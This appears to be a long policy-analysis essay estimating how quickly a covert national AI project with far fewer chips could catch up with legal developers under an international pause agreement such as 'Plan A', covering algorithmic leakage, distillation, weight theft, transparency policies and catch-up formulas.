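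The same is probably true of reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks it works poorly or not at all below a certain scale, but calls the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI suggests that training models to reason would have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became important at the scale of GPT-4. The covert project's run would be about 85 times the size of GPT-4's.

The older method used as the reference determines how much scale-dependence adds to the efficiency gap. Suppose that both projects train Transformers and the legal one uses 100 times the compute. The legal project's training efficiency is six times the covert project's if the reference is LSTMs, but the two are equally efficient if the reference is Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of reference can make progress look exponential or nonexistent.

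The Transformer's steeper curve still makes hardware more valuable. According to the fitted slopes, a hundredfold cut in compute increases the part of the loss above the floor by 36 per cent for an LSTM and 53 per cent for a Transformer. A forecast that starts from a modern scaling curve already includes this effect, so also multiplying the hundredfold hardware gap by six would count the same disadvantage twice.

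Even with today's methods as the baseline, a new method would widen the gap. If it improved on the Transformer's slope by as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM's, and the covert project copied it immediately, the legal project would gain six times as much from it, and the total gap would rise from 100 to 600. Such methods seem rare. Gundlach and colleagues identify only two important scale-dependent changes in eleven years, and one of them was a correction to earlier advice.

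Under *Plan A* the difference could become much larger, because legal compute keeps growing. Forethought says the plan would take the largest training runs from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. If the covert project could still manage 10^27, a method with the same advantage in slope would be worth nearly 90 times as much to the legal project as to the covert one. Some methods might work only above 10^30 FLOP, so the covert project could read about them but not use them. Forethought adds that larger runs make such methods easier to notice, so legal developers might struggle to hold back algorithmic progress as the plan intends.

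The training cap in MIRI's draft treaty would shift the advantage to the covert project, because its runs would be about 1,700 times as large as any legal one. It would gain 18 times as much as a legal developer from a method whose benefit grows with compute, even one that legal researchers had published.

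## How much do algorithms from legal projects narrow the gap?

If legal and covert projects both receive every new method as soon as anyone finds it, the efficiency gap closes but the hardware gap stays the same. In the reference example, a method that triples training efficiency raises the legal project's effective compute from 100 units to 300 and the covert project's from 1 to 3, so the ratio is still 100 to 1.

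The covert project can still train a much better model than before. If methods improved threefold a year for five years and both projects got every improvement, the covert project's effective compute would rise 243-fold, well past the 100 units that the legal project started with. Copying would leave the covert project just as far behind the legal one, but it would bring it much closer to any fixed level of capability that governments consider dangerous.

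### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) calls these two results the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that training a model to a given standard gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model each year. The largest investors benefit from this too, so they tend to reach new capabilities first and to have more advanced ones by the time smaller developers catch up to that level.

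The leaders keep their advantage only while better performance is worth having. Classifiers passed 99 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and after that there was little left to gain and smaller developers could catch up. An agreement could create a similar ceiling by law, such as Plan A's shared limit on companies' capabilities. If companies stayed at that limit for years, the access effect would bring a covert project steadily closer to it. The companies would still have far more chips to run their models on.

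Some of the fall in training costs comes from cheaper chips, which a covert project can't buy. In an older CNAS projection, the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. A study cited by Pilz and colleagues found that chip performance per dollar doubles every two years. At that rate, cheaper chips would account for a factor of about 5.7 over the five years, and better methods for the remaining factor of about 180. A covert project with a frozen stock of hardware could benefit only from the better methods.

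Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that everyone gets efficiency improvements equally and can use only the models they train themselves. A covert project would probably get some methods late and others never. It might also use models that legal developers had trained.

### Delay and leakage

Late methods and missing methods have very different effects. Suppose that legal training efficiency grows by a factor g each year. A fraction f of that progress, measured in logarithms, reaches the covert project after a delay of d years. (Measuring in logarithms means that if the legal project gains 100-fold and half of the progress transfers, the covert project gains tenfold.) If the two start level and the covert project discovers nothing itself, then once the delay has passed

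efficiency gap after t years = g^((1 − f) × t + f × d)

The table sets g at 3.

| Share of progress that transfers | Delay | Gap after one year | Gap after five years | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 months | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| All | 1 year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Half | none | 1.7 | 16 | 243 |
| Half | 1 year | 3 | 27 | 421 |

Receiving legal projects' algorithms late puts a covert project behind by a fixed factor in training efficiency, however long the agreement lasts, but the gap keeps growing if some methods never reach it. After the first two years, a project that received half of all progress instantly would be worse off than one that received everything a year late.

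The largest numbers in the table overstate the gap because they leave out the covert project's own research. If it could rediscover a fifth of the progress that it failed to copy, the five-year gap would fall from 16 to 9. If both sides' experiment compute stays constant, the research equation with a = 0.5 and b = 1 gives a long-run efficiency gap of only about 10, even for a project that copies nothing. Gaps in the hundreds require legal progress to keep tripling every year, which would probably take ever more research hardware.

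### What a covert project could copy

A new architecture or optimiser takes only a few pages to describe. A researcher can remember the main idea, and a team that reads about it can rebuild it on its own chips. The Plan A team expects advances like these to spread easily and three other kinds to spread poorly: large libraries of training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards), software designed together with particular hardware, and methods that help only at large scale.

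The advances that a covert project could easily copy may be a fairly small share of recent progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. This estimate excludes the Transformer itself and the corrected advice on model size. The paper's author, who claims no expertise in training language models, thinks much of the remaining progress came from better data and from tuning software to particular machines. Tuning takes constant work because the machines keep changing, but its gains are limited because no chip can exceed its peak speed.

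Data is harder to copy than an idea. A covert project could read exactly how a company built a dataset and still have to build its own. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments. Patel and Han found a 12-fold efficiency gain from newer data and a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes. These figures suggest that a project that copied the recipes but was stuck with the old data would get about a third of the total progress, on a log scale, and would be 12 times less efficient than a project with both. Patel and Han used public datasets, which a covert project could have downloaded, but it couldn't do the same with datasets that companies keep private.

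Covert projects also need practical skill, such as knowing why a training run has become unstable or which published claims will hold up in a larger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Both can read published papers and study their rivals' products, so they would need far fewer experiments if copying took almost no work.

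Epoch AI also doubts that copying favours small developers very much, because large ones copy too, by following the academic literature and hiring researchers away from smaller laboratories. This argument is weaker for a covert project. It would publish nothing and its staff could hardly leave for a legal competitor, so it would copy legal projects without being copied in return. But it couldn't openly recruit people who had already made a method work, and hiring them may be the quickest way to learn methods that depend on practical skill.

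### How quickly followers catch up

A team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. By then, DeepMind had revealed only the general design, not the exact architecture or training methods. On one measure of accuracy, the academics' version scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Epoch AI estimates that the academics' version used about half as much training compute.

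Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first released o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Epoch AI also reports hearing second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real lags longer.

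In both cases the followers learned that something was possible before they learned how to do it. That knowledge is valuable by itself, because a laboratory will put far more effort into an approach it knows works. Even if legal developers released a product and kept every detail secret, the release would still help a covert project decide what to work on.

Even if a follower understood a rival's new methods on the day of release, a fresh training run might take three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The follower would therefore lag by at least the length of a training run on any improvement that requires training a new model from scratch.

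Epoch AI describes open models, whose weights anyone can download, as staying a roughly constant distance behind the frontier. In the transfer model, this would happen if nearly all methods reached the followers after a delay. If a large share of methods never reached them, and they couldn't find substitutes, they would fall further behind each year.

But the developers of open models have also kept buying chips. Epoch AI finds that their training compute has fallen only somewhat further behind the frontier, and suspects that Chinese laboratories have kept up in capabilities because the overall gap in compute hasn't changed much. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips therefore shouldn't expect its lag to stay constant. The lag of open models is also a poor measure of how long algorithms take to spread, because it also depends on their developers having fewer chips and training on rivals'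 outputs.

Overall, Epoch AI judges that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though it acknowledges that the evidence is limited. A covert project in the reference example would face a gap ten times as large.

### How fast do methods improve?

A delay matters more when methods improve faster, and estimates of that pace vary widely. A review by Epoch AI collects them, including two from teams led by Anson Ho (2024 and 2025) and one from Aaron Scher (2025). The review's author, who worked on some of these studies, adds his own guess.

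| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's team, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining compute needed for a given performance, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho's team, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Progress on benchmarks that growth in training compute doesn't explain |
| Scher, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (around his overall guess of 20) | Fall in the least compute that any model needed to reach a given score, 2023 to 2025 |
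| Epoch AI's reviewer | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training, including post-training |

The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out much of what companies have worked on since 2023. Its statistical model also assumes that improvements help equally at every scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this assumption makes the result largely an artefact, because the Transformer's advantage grows with larger training runs and the method counts that growth as new progress, even if nobody has changed the algorithm.

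Epoch AI's reviewer also reports that one of his own papers assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

For the sixfold estimate, Ho's team first worked out how much a model's scores improve with extra compute when its methods stay the same, then attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. The first step is the weak point, because the main analysis relied on 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. Two other calculations in the same study gave 10-fold and 20-fold a year.

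Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to catch up with earlier models falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the first model to reach it and the later models that matched it with less compute. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the scores with the best data was nearly 60-fold. A comparison of two Chinese models fits the higher end. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year.

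Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, which shows how far a few models can distort a trend. A critic suspected that two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were inflating the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress. Later developers have had more chance to train for the benchmarks, and their models often use more computation per answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

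Progress looks slower in a much smaller model. Nanochat, a recent public project by Andrej Karpathy, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning. Without the hardware factor, the saving is 100-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. The split is a guess, and a model this small would miss most of the gains that grow with scale.

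These figures aren't interchangeable in the transfer model. A high catch-up rate means that the compute needed to reach old capabilities falls quickly, which helps a covert project in absolute terms, but the leaders may be advancing too. Scher deliberately included models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, so adding a separate bonus for such training to his rate would count the same gain twice.

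If algorithmic efficiency improved 10-fold a year instead of threefold, a four-month delay would leave an efficiency gap of 2.2-fold instead of 1.4-fold. That difference is small compared with a hundredfold gap in hardware. But if half of all progress never transferred, the gap after five years would be 316-fold instead of 16-fold. Uncertainty about the pace of progress therefore matters much more if some of it stays secret than if everything leaks quickly.

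### Learning from a legal model's outputs

A covert project could learn from a legal developer's models as well as its methods. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defines distillation as using the outputs of a more advanced "teacher" model to improve a less advanced "student". Major AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation differs from copying algorithms because the student can gain abilities even if its developer never learns how the teacher was trained.

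Epoch AI thinks distillation gives developers with little compute their best chance of keeping up, and guesses that it cuts the training compute they need several-fold. The evidence for this is patchy. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 trained it on a sixth as many tokens (word fragments) as comparable models, but distillation was only part of their process. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and people comparing the two preferred the larger model only about 56 per cent of the time. However, the smaller model does noticeably worse on some other tests.

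Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. DeepSeek used around 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude models, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens.

Smaller distilled models, or students, retain less of their teacher's ability. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A student distilled from R1 with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. On a mathematics test, the same two students scored 94.3 and 83.9 per cent, against R1's 97.3, so smaller models retain a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge. Epoch AI's author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

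If distillation saved a covert project fivefold in training compute, a 100-fold total gap would shrink to 20-fold. But the saving applies only to abilities the teacher already has, so distillation helps a student catch up with its teacher more than surpass it. Strong reasoning also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, so a covert project would still have to build training environments and devote compute to them.

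Legal developers could reserve their best models for selected customers. Plan A expresses reluctance to restrict access very far, because it aims to preserve the public's access to frontier AI. It proposes some protections against distillation, but the AI Futures Project lists better ways to bound the gain as a subject for further research.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a finished model's weights would be worse. RAND describes weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute, and a thief would get the benefit of all three. Theft is therefore the only channel that bypasses the hardware gap in training. A covert project with a hundredth of the legal project's chips could obtain a model that would have taken it years to train, or that it could never have trained.

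A covert project that stole a legal project's model would still have only a hundredth as many chips to run it on. If the legal project could run a million copies, the covert one could run 10,000, assuming both used the same share of their hardware. The stolen model would also soon be outdated if legal developers kept improving theirs. But the covert project could do damage without matching its rival, since 10,000 copies of a model as good as a top human expert could be enough to speed up secret research considerably.

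The Plan A team thinks that leaked weights would greatly accelerate covert projects, though not necessarily with fatal results. It proposes keeping weights inside guarded data centres and limiting the total data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a ten-terabyte model would take nearly four months to get out, while a written description of a new architecture could leave in less than a second. This difference in size is a large part of why the team tries to protect weights but not most algorithms.

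In the scenario, governments become confident enough in their security to resume larger training runs in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says this date could slip without harming the plan, since the governments could extend the pause. It matters more that they can eventually agree on whether theft is possible.

### Publishing everything

Plan A goes further than tolerating leaks. Under a policy called total research transparency, companies would publish nearly all their code, experiments and results at once. Weights, many of the datasets and a few other sensitive details would stay inside the research sites. Members of the public could buy computing time there to run their own experiments on the latest models.

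The case for making AI research public is mostly about overseeing AI companies rather than about covert projects. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes how hard it was to assess the risks at AI companies from outside. METR had to decide in advance which questions to ask and justify each one, and the companies could then redact what their answers revealed. If everyone could see the research, outside scientists could follow up whatever looked worrying, and checking whether a company obeyed a rule would be almost trivial. The author concedes that the policy would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and give up much of the United States' lead over China, and expects that governments will probably have to settle for outside audits.

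The Plan A team has considered arrangements tighter than total transparency. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a security boundary that only they, approved reports and the model weights needed at data centres that serve users could leave. Under "algorithmic security", the researchers would have to stay inside too, because people can memorise algorithms. The team guesses that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. It calls these guesses very rough and would like security experts to make their own.

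The next table shows the transfer model's results for these guesses over five years, assuming no delay and no research by the covert project. It compares threefold annual progress by legal projects with an illustrative slower pace of 1.3-fold.

| Policy | Covert project's gain at 3-fold a year | Efficiency gap at 3-fold | Covert project's gain at 1.3-fold a year | Efficiency gap at 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
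| Total transparency (67% leaks) | 40 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Filtered transparency (47%) | 13 | 18 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Algorithmic security (14%) | 2.2 | 113 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

If legal developers published everything but improved their methods only 1.3-fold a year, a covert project would gain about as much as if they improved them threefold a year and kept nearly everything secret. Plan A considers real secrecy extremely difficult to achieve, so its main protection against leaks is to slow algorithmic progress, which leaves fewer new algorithms to leak. It would have legal developers improve mostly by adding compute, and favour methods that a small project can't use.

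The table also shows that if the slowing fails, with full publication and threefold progress each year, the covert project would become 40 times as efficient in five years. Its rival would still be far ahead, but the covert project would have learned most of what it needed from published research.

One commenter on Plan A considers that risk unacceptable. He thinks researchers will probably discover a learning algorithm so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that under this policy they would publish it. A hardware gap would then offer little protection. He would restrict the sharing of advanced AI research, as governments restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons and military radar, and let American and Chinese officials monitor each other's laboratories.

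Another commenter objected that those officials would learn about the new algorithm too, and that their governments are the ones most able to assemble a large hidden stock of chips, so secrecy would keep the method from small groups but not from the most likely cheats. The critic accepted that it would be very bad for both governments to have the algorithm, but still preferred this to publishing it, mainly because secrecy might delay the discovery. One of Plan A's authors replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. He was open to a stricter version if governments were willing and someone could find ways to limit the harm.

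The two sides also disagree about whether publication speeds up research. The critic argues that most advances in AI came from researchers giving knowledge away, as Google did with the Transformer. The team answers that a company has less reason to look for better algorithms if its competitors will see them immediately. Epoch AI, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow, makes a similar point about research that rivals could copy cheaply. Both effects are probably real, since open publication makes researchers more productive but their discoveries less profitable. Lower profits wouldn't stop academics or governments, who often do research for other reasons.

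The paper describes the weaker incentive to race as a second layer of defence, behind direct regulation of how fast companies improve their algorithms. Regulation therefore has to produce most of the slowdown, while publication makes violations easier to see.

Banning an algorithm after it is published won't keep it from a covert project. Forethought observes that Plan A lets companies research new algorithms as long as they publish them, after which the governments decide which are too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms would accumulate in public, and a government that broke the deal could adopt them all almost at once. A covert project could use them while the deal was still in force. If the banned algorithms together multiplied effective compute by ten, a covert project that used them could shrink a hundredfold gap in effective compute to tenfold.

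To prevent this, regulators would have to slow the discovery of dangerous methods as well as their use, most likely by restricting large experiments. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't know how much that would slow progress. Barnett's finding that about half of 36 past innovations needed no more than eight H100s suggests that such restrictions might not slow it much. If so, the AI Futures Project says, governments may need another measure, such as a limit on total compute.

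## How long would a covert project take to catch up?

A covert project that can't add chips can only become more capable by using its existing chips better. Suppose a certain AI system takes R times as much effective compute as the project has today, and the project's training efficiency grows by a factor g every year. That growth includes its own discoveries and anything it copies or steals. After t years its effective compute has grown by g^t, so it can build the system when g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives

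t = ln(R) / ln(g)

With a hundredfold shortfall and a threefold gain each year, catching up takes ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.61 / 1.10, or about 4.2 years. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the hidden chips fail each year, so it uses 0.9 × g instead of g.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Years to make up 10-fold | Years to make up 100-fold | Years to make up 1,000-fold | Years to make up 100-fold with failing chips |
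|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11 | 17 | 15 |
| 1.2-fold | 13 | 25 | 38 | 60 |

Catch-up time depends on the logarithm of the shortfall, so a large error about hardware can matter less than a modest error about the pace of progress. If a project that improves threefold a year had a tenth of the expected chips, it would need two more years. If it had the expected chips but improved only 1.5-fold a year, it would need seven more years. Estimates of the recent pace range from about threefold to tenfold a year or more. A covert project under an agreement might improve much more slowly, because it can do little research itself and the legal developers it copies may have to slow down.

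Chip failures delay a covert project most when its training efficiency improves slowly. If efficiency improves 1.2-fold a year, failures more than double the time the project needs to catch up. A project that improved by less than about 11 per cent a year would fall further behind.

### A fixed target and a moving one

These are times to reach a fixed capability. Overtaking a legal developer that keeps improving takes longer. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor h each year, the covert project needs

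t = ln(R) / [ln(g) − ln(h)]

and it never catches up unless g is larger than h. Suppose the leader's hardware grows 2.6-fold a year and its methods improve 1.3-fold, so that h is about 3.4. A covert project gaining 1.5-fold a year would fall further behind every year. Even one that gained fourfold a year would need 27 years to make up a hundredfold gap.

*Plan A* would hold legal developers at a fixed capability level for several years, though. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the greatest human experts, and use it to work on making more powerful systems safe. Their hardware could keep growing, but the permitted capability would not, so the first formula gives the time a covert project would take to match it.

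The legal developers move on to superintelligence in 2040, so a covert project that starts in January 2030 has ten years to get there first. To make up a hundredfold shortfall in compute by then, it would have to improve its training efficiency about 1.6-fold a year. A thousandfold shortfall would require a twofold improvement each year. The deadline could move. Scott Alexander writes that the scenario starts its intelligence explosion in 2040 mainly for the sake of the story, and that if trusted AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time. Such a long delay would be safe only if the governments had already found any hidden project.

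### The covert branch of AI 2040

*Plan A* includes a branch in which China attempts a covert project with about 500,000 H100e. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement said that the project starts with AI below the level of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), and that the branch implies it would reach TED-AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. A team member replied with an explanation for the slow progress and didn't dispute the dates. On those dates, the project would finish about four years after the legal developers.

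The dates imply a fairly slow rate of improvement. If the project had a hundredfold shortfall at the start of 2030 and made it up in 13 years, it improved about 1.4-fold a year. A thousandfold shortfall would imply 1.7-fold a year. Both figures assume that none of the project's chips fail.

Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, quotes the branch as giving the project less than a 10 per cent chance of success, which would require it both to stay undetected and to progress fast enough. The branch concludes that the attempt wouldn't be worth making. But a faster project has to hide for less time. If inspectors had a 15 per cent chance of finding it in any year, it would have a 20 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years and a 44 per cent chance of staying hidden for five. If the branch underestimates the pace of research, the project is therefore more likely both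 to progress fast enough and to stay hidden for as long as it needs.

The reader who quoted the figure disagreed with the conclusion. He thought China might sign the agreement and still run a covert project, because slowing America down would be a gain even if the project failed. But that gain is a stronger reason to sign than to cheat, because the agreement would slow America down with or without a covert project, and the discovery of one could end the agreement.

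The first reader also worried that the United States would have used up its whole lead by the time the project succeeded. The team member replied that by 2040 new technology, such as lie detectors and AI monitoring that protects secrets, would make both governments very confident that no covert project existed. That technology may not arrive in time. Elsewhere in the thread, a member of the team put the chance of such lie detectors at about two thirds if AI stays at the level of top human experts, and about 95 per cent with superintelligence. Without them, inspectors would have to keep relying on informants, records and intelligence agencies throughout the pause.

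### Ten years for one year of work

One commenter asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do the one year of work left when the race stopped. The commenter noted that the pause takes full effect early in 2030, and that superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the branch where everyone keeps racing. The commenter also wondered why the project would have to start below TED-AI when legal developers were spreading AI that good around the world, and doubted that China would agree to keep its models a year behind America's.

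The team answered that the covert project would have much less compute. The missing year is how long the research would take a leading company in a race, using all its chips and buying more. A project with a small fraction of those chips would take longer to do the same research.

The AI Futures Project has published an estimate of how much longer. Its best guess is that ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. If the same relationship holds beyond a factor of ten, the slowdown for the team's 30-fold gap before the deal is

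6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14

One year of work becomes 14, which would take the covert project from early 2030 to early 2044. The team hasn't said that it calculated the date this way, and the close match may be partly luck. The ends of the team's interval give 6 and 22 years. The result also depends on how much hardware the project has. A 100-fold compute gap would turn one year into 36. If the project had the team's median of 1.5 million H100e instead of 500,000, the gap would be about 10-fold and the work would take six years, ending well before 2040.

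This calculation leaves out copying, which the catch-up formula includes. The covert project has to close its initial 30-fold gap and also match the hardware and better methods the leading company would have gained in the missing year. The next table assumes that the leader's hardware would have grown 2.6-fold, and compares three rates of improvement in its methods. A hundredfold improvement in one year would be far above the recent pace, but possible if AI systems had taken over much of the research.

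| Improvement in the leader's methods in the missing year | Total shortfall | Years at 3-fold a year | Years at 1.5-fold a year | Yearly gain that would take 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 234 | 5.0 | 13 | 1.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 780 | 6.1 | 16 | 1.6-fold |
| 100-fold | 7,800 | 8.2 | 22 | 1.9-fold |

A covert project could quite possibly take more than ten years to do one year of work, but having less hardware wouldn't be enough to cause that delay. In every row, a covert project that kept improving threefold a year would finish before 2040. For the team's dates to hold, its improvement would have to slow to between 1.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year.

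Whether the covert project would progress that slowly depends mostly on legal research. If legal methods kept improving threefold a year and 67 per cent of that progress leaked, which is the team's guess for when all research is published, leaks alone would improve the covert project's methods about 2.1-fold a year. The project would then make up the smallest shortfall in the table in seven years. If regulation slowed legal progress to 1.3-fold a year, leaks would improve its methods only 1.2-fold a year, and catching up would take 31 years. If its own research improved them a further 1.25-fold a year, it would take about 14.

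The reply to the reader is therefore sound only if governments slow the discovery of new algorithms. If they fail, the covert project could have superintelligence by 2037, even with the hardware gap the team expects.

Anyone might be able to use legal AI at the top-expert level, but its weights would stay in guarded data centres, so a covert project could study it without having a copy. If distillation (training a model on the legal AI's outputs) cut the compute the project needed fivefold, the project would catch up about four years sooner, assuming training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year. Stealing the weights would eliminate most of the delay.

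A covert project might also use legal hardware. One commenter on the announcement says Plan A's transparency plan concedes in a footnote that a covert project could hide its research inside work on monitored machines. Small experiments would be the easiest to disguise, and they were enough for many of the innovations Barnett studied. The project could then keep its own chips for larger experiments and training. Hiding a frontier training run this way would be much harder, because the run would occupy a large part of a data centre for months.

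Scott Alexander gives a similar catch-up time, though for a larger project. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that a country which hid 1.5 per cent of its compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive military advantage, a calculation he attributes to the AI Futures Project. If he means 1.5 per cent of the world's compute, the project would have six times the hardware of the one in the covert branch. By the team's estimate of how compute affects speed, its research would be about four times as fast, which would cut 14 years to three and a half. The catch-up formula gives a smaller saving, about four and a half years at 1.5-fold a year, but this would still bring the total below ten years.

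Alexander may have combined the largest stock that inspectors could miss with a time the team calculated for a smaller stock. If he instead means 1.5 per cent of China's own compute, the project would be smaller than the one in the branch, and a catch-up time of more than a decade would be consistent with the team's dates.

### When AI systems do the research

In the covert branch, the project takes about 13 years to reach TED-AI and then only about one more to reach superintelligence. The second step is probably faster because TED-AI can do the research itself.

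A team member also imagined a covert project under a complete shutdown of AI development. It had 100,000 chips and improved its algorithms 10-fold to 100-fold between 2030 and 2040, or 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year. He expected that in 2040 it would be a few years from fully automating its research, and that it would probably have superintelligence within a few years of automating it. That last step is slower than in the branch, but the project has a fifth of the chips. If a tenth of the compute makes research six times slower, a fifth makes it about 3.5 times slower, so the two examples roughly agree.

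An automated project needs chips to run its AI researchers, carry out the experiments they design, and train the next model. If it divided 500,000 H100e equally among these jobs, each would get about 167,000. The project could then run about 167,000 AI researchers if each needed one H100e, but fewer than 1,700 if each needed 100. A large country might be able to recruit 1,700 human experts instead, though they would be more likely to reveal the project.

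The project could use every chip for research for several years and then pause research for one large training run, instead of permanently reserving some chips for training. In 100 days, all its chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, while a third of them could perform about 6 × 10^26. The project would lose 100 days of research, but making up for a run a third as large would take almost three years if training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year.

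Automation creates a feedback loop. Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find further improvements sooner. Working against this is b, the research equation's measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let q be the percentage by which research effort rises when the project's methods become 1 per cent more efficient. The yearly percentage gain in training efficiency, A, is then proportional to

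A^(q − b)

If q is larger than b, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If q is smaller, progress slows down even though AI systems are doing all the work.

This example assumes that b is 1, and that experiment compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and AI labour for one third. If better methods only allow the project to run more researchers, q is about a third. The project would then be improving at about a fifth of its original percentage rate by the time its methods were ten times as efficient. If better methods also reduced the compute needed for experiments by the same proportion, q would be 1 and the rate would stay constant. If the AI researchers also became more intelligent, q could then rise above 1 and start an intelligence explosion.

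This condition doesn't depend on the amount of hardware, so a small project's progress can accelerate under the same circumstances as a large one's. But the small project starts at a slower pace and takes longer to reach every stage. If a leading company's explosion took a month, a project that did research 14 times more slowly would need about 14 months. A government would therefore have to worry about a small hidden cluster if it expected explosions to take weeks, but could be fairly relaxed if it expected them to take several years.

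The comparison doesn't hold if research needs experiments of a minimum size. Suppose only a test using 10^27 FLOP could show whether a new method worked in the most advanced models. The covert project could run one in 58 days, or about six a year, if it used all its compute for these tests. A legal developer with 50 million H100e could run one in 14 hours. However many AI researchers the covert project had, most of them would be waiting for results. Better methods wouldn't help if the size of a useful test grew with the models.

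Experiments that take a fixed time on any number of chips would hold back the leader more, because its extra hardware can't shorten them.

### If the agreement starts late

A member of the Plan A team told a reader that covert projects are much more worrying if the agreement begins deep into the intelligence explosion, for example once AI systems can do all the coding in AI research. He thought things looked very good if the agreement began a year before then, as in the scenario, and even better if it began earlier.

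This leaves the covert project more work than the reader counted. The team member measured from the agreement to automated coding, while the reader measured from the full pause to superintelligence. Both could be right if superintelligence follows soon after automated coding, or if the agreement begins some time before the pause takes full effect.

The most serious problem with a late start is that the project could begin with an automated researcher. A government wouldn't have to steal one if a company in its own country had already built it, because the government could copy the weights before inspectors arrived. Its project would then skip most of the 13 years that the project in the branch spends getting to TED-AI, and begin close to the final stage, which takes the project in the branch about a year. It would also need fewer human researchers, so fewer people could expose it.

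Starting the agreement later would help even a covert project that had no such system. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in the extra year and the hidden share stayed the same, the project would have 2.6 times the hardware. If methods also improved threefold, its effective compute would be about eight times as high when the agreement began. Under the agreement, with effective compute growing 1.5-fold a year, the same gain would take about five years. Waiting one more year to sign would therefore shorten the time governments had after signing by about five years.

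Starting early is harder politically. The same team member expects governments to be more willing to take drastic measures later, when AI has larger effects on the world, but he warns that acting then could be too late. He favours pursuing every route to an agreement now instead of waiting for a more receptive government.

If an agreement did start late, governments could order companies to delete their most capable models or lock them away, but they would have no good way to check that nobody had kept a copy. A ten-terabyte model fits on a single large hard drive, which is much easier to hide than half a million chips.

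## How uncertain are these estimates, and which unknowns matter most?

With plausible inputs, the catch-up formula estimates that a covert project would need anywhere from three to thirty years to catch up. Some of that range comes from quantities people could count, such as the chips in a country, and some from quantities researchers can only infer, such as the share of algorithmic progress that leaks. The formula may also have the wrong form, because it assumes that methods improve smoothly, and a single discovery could break that assumption.

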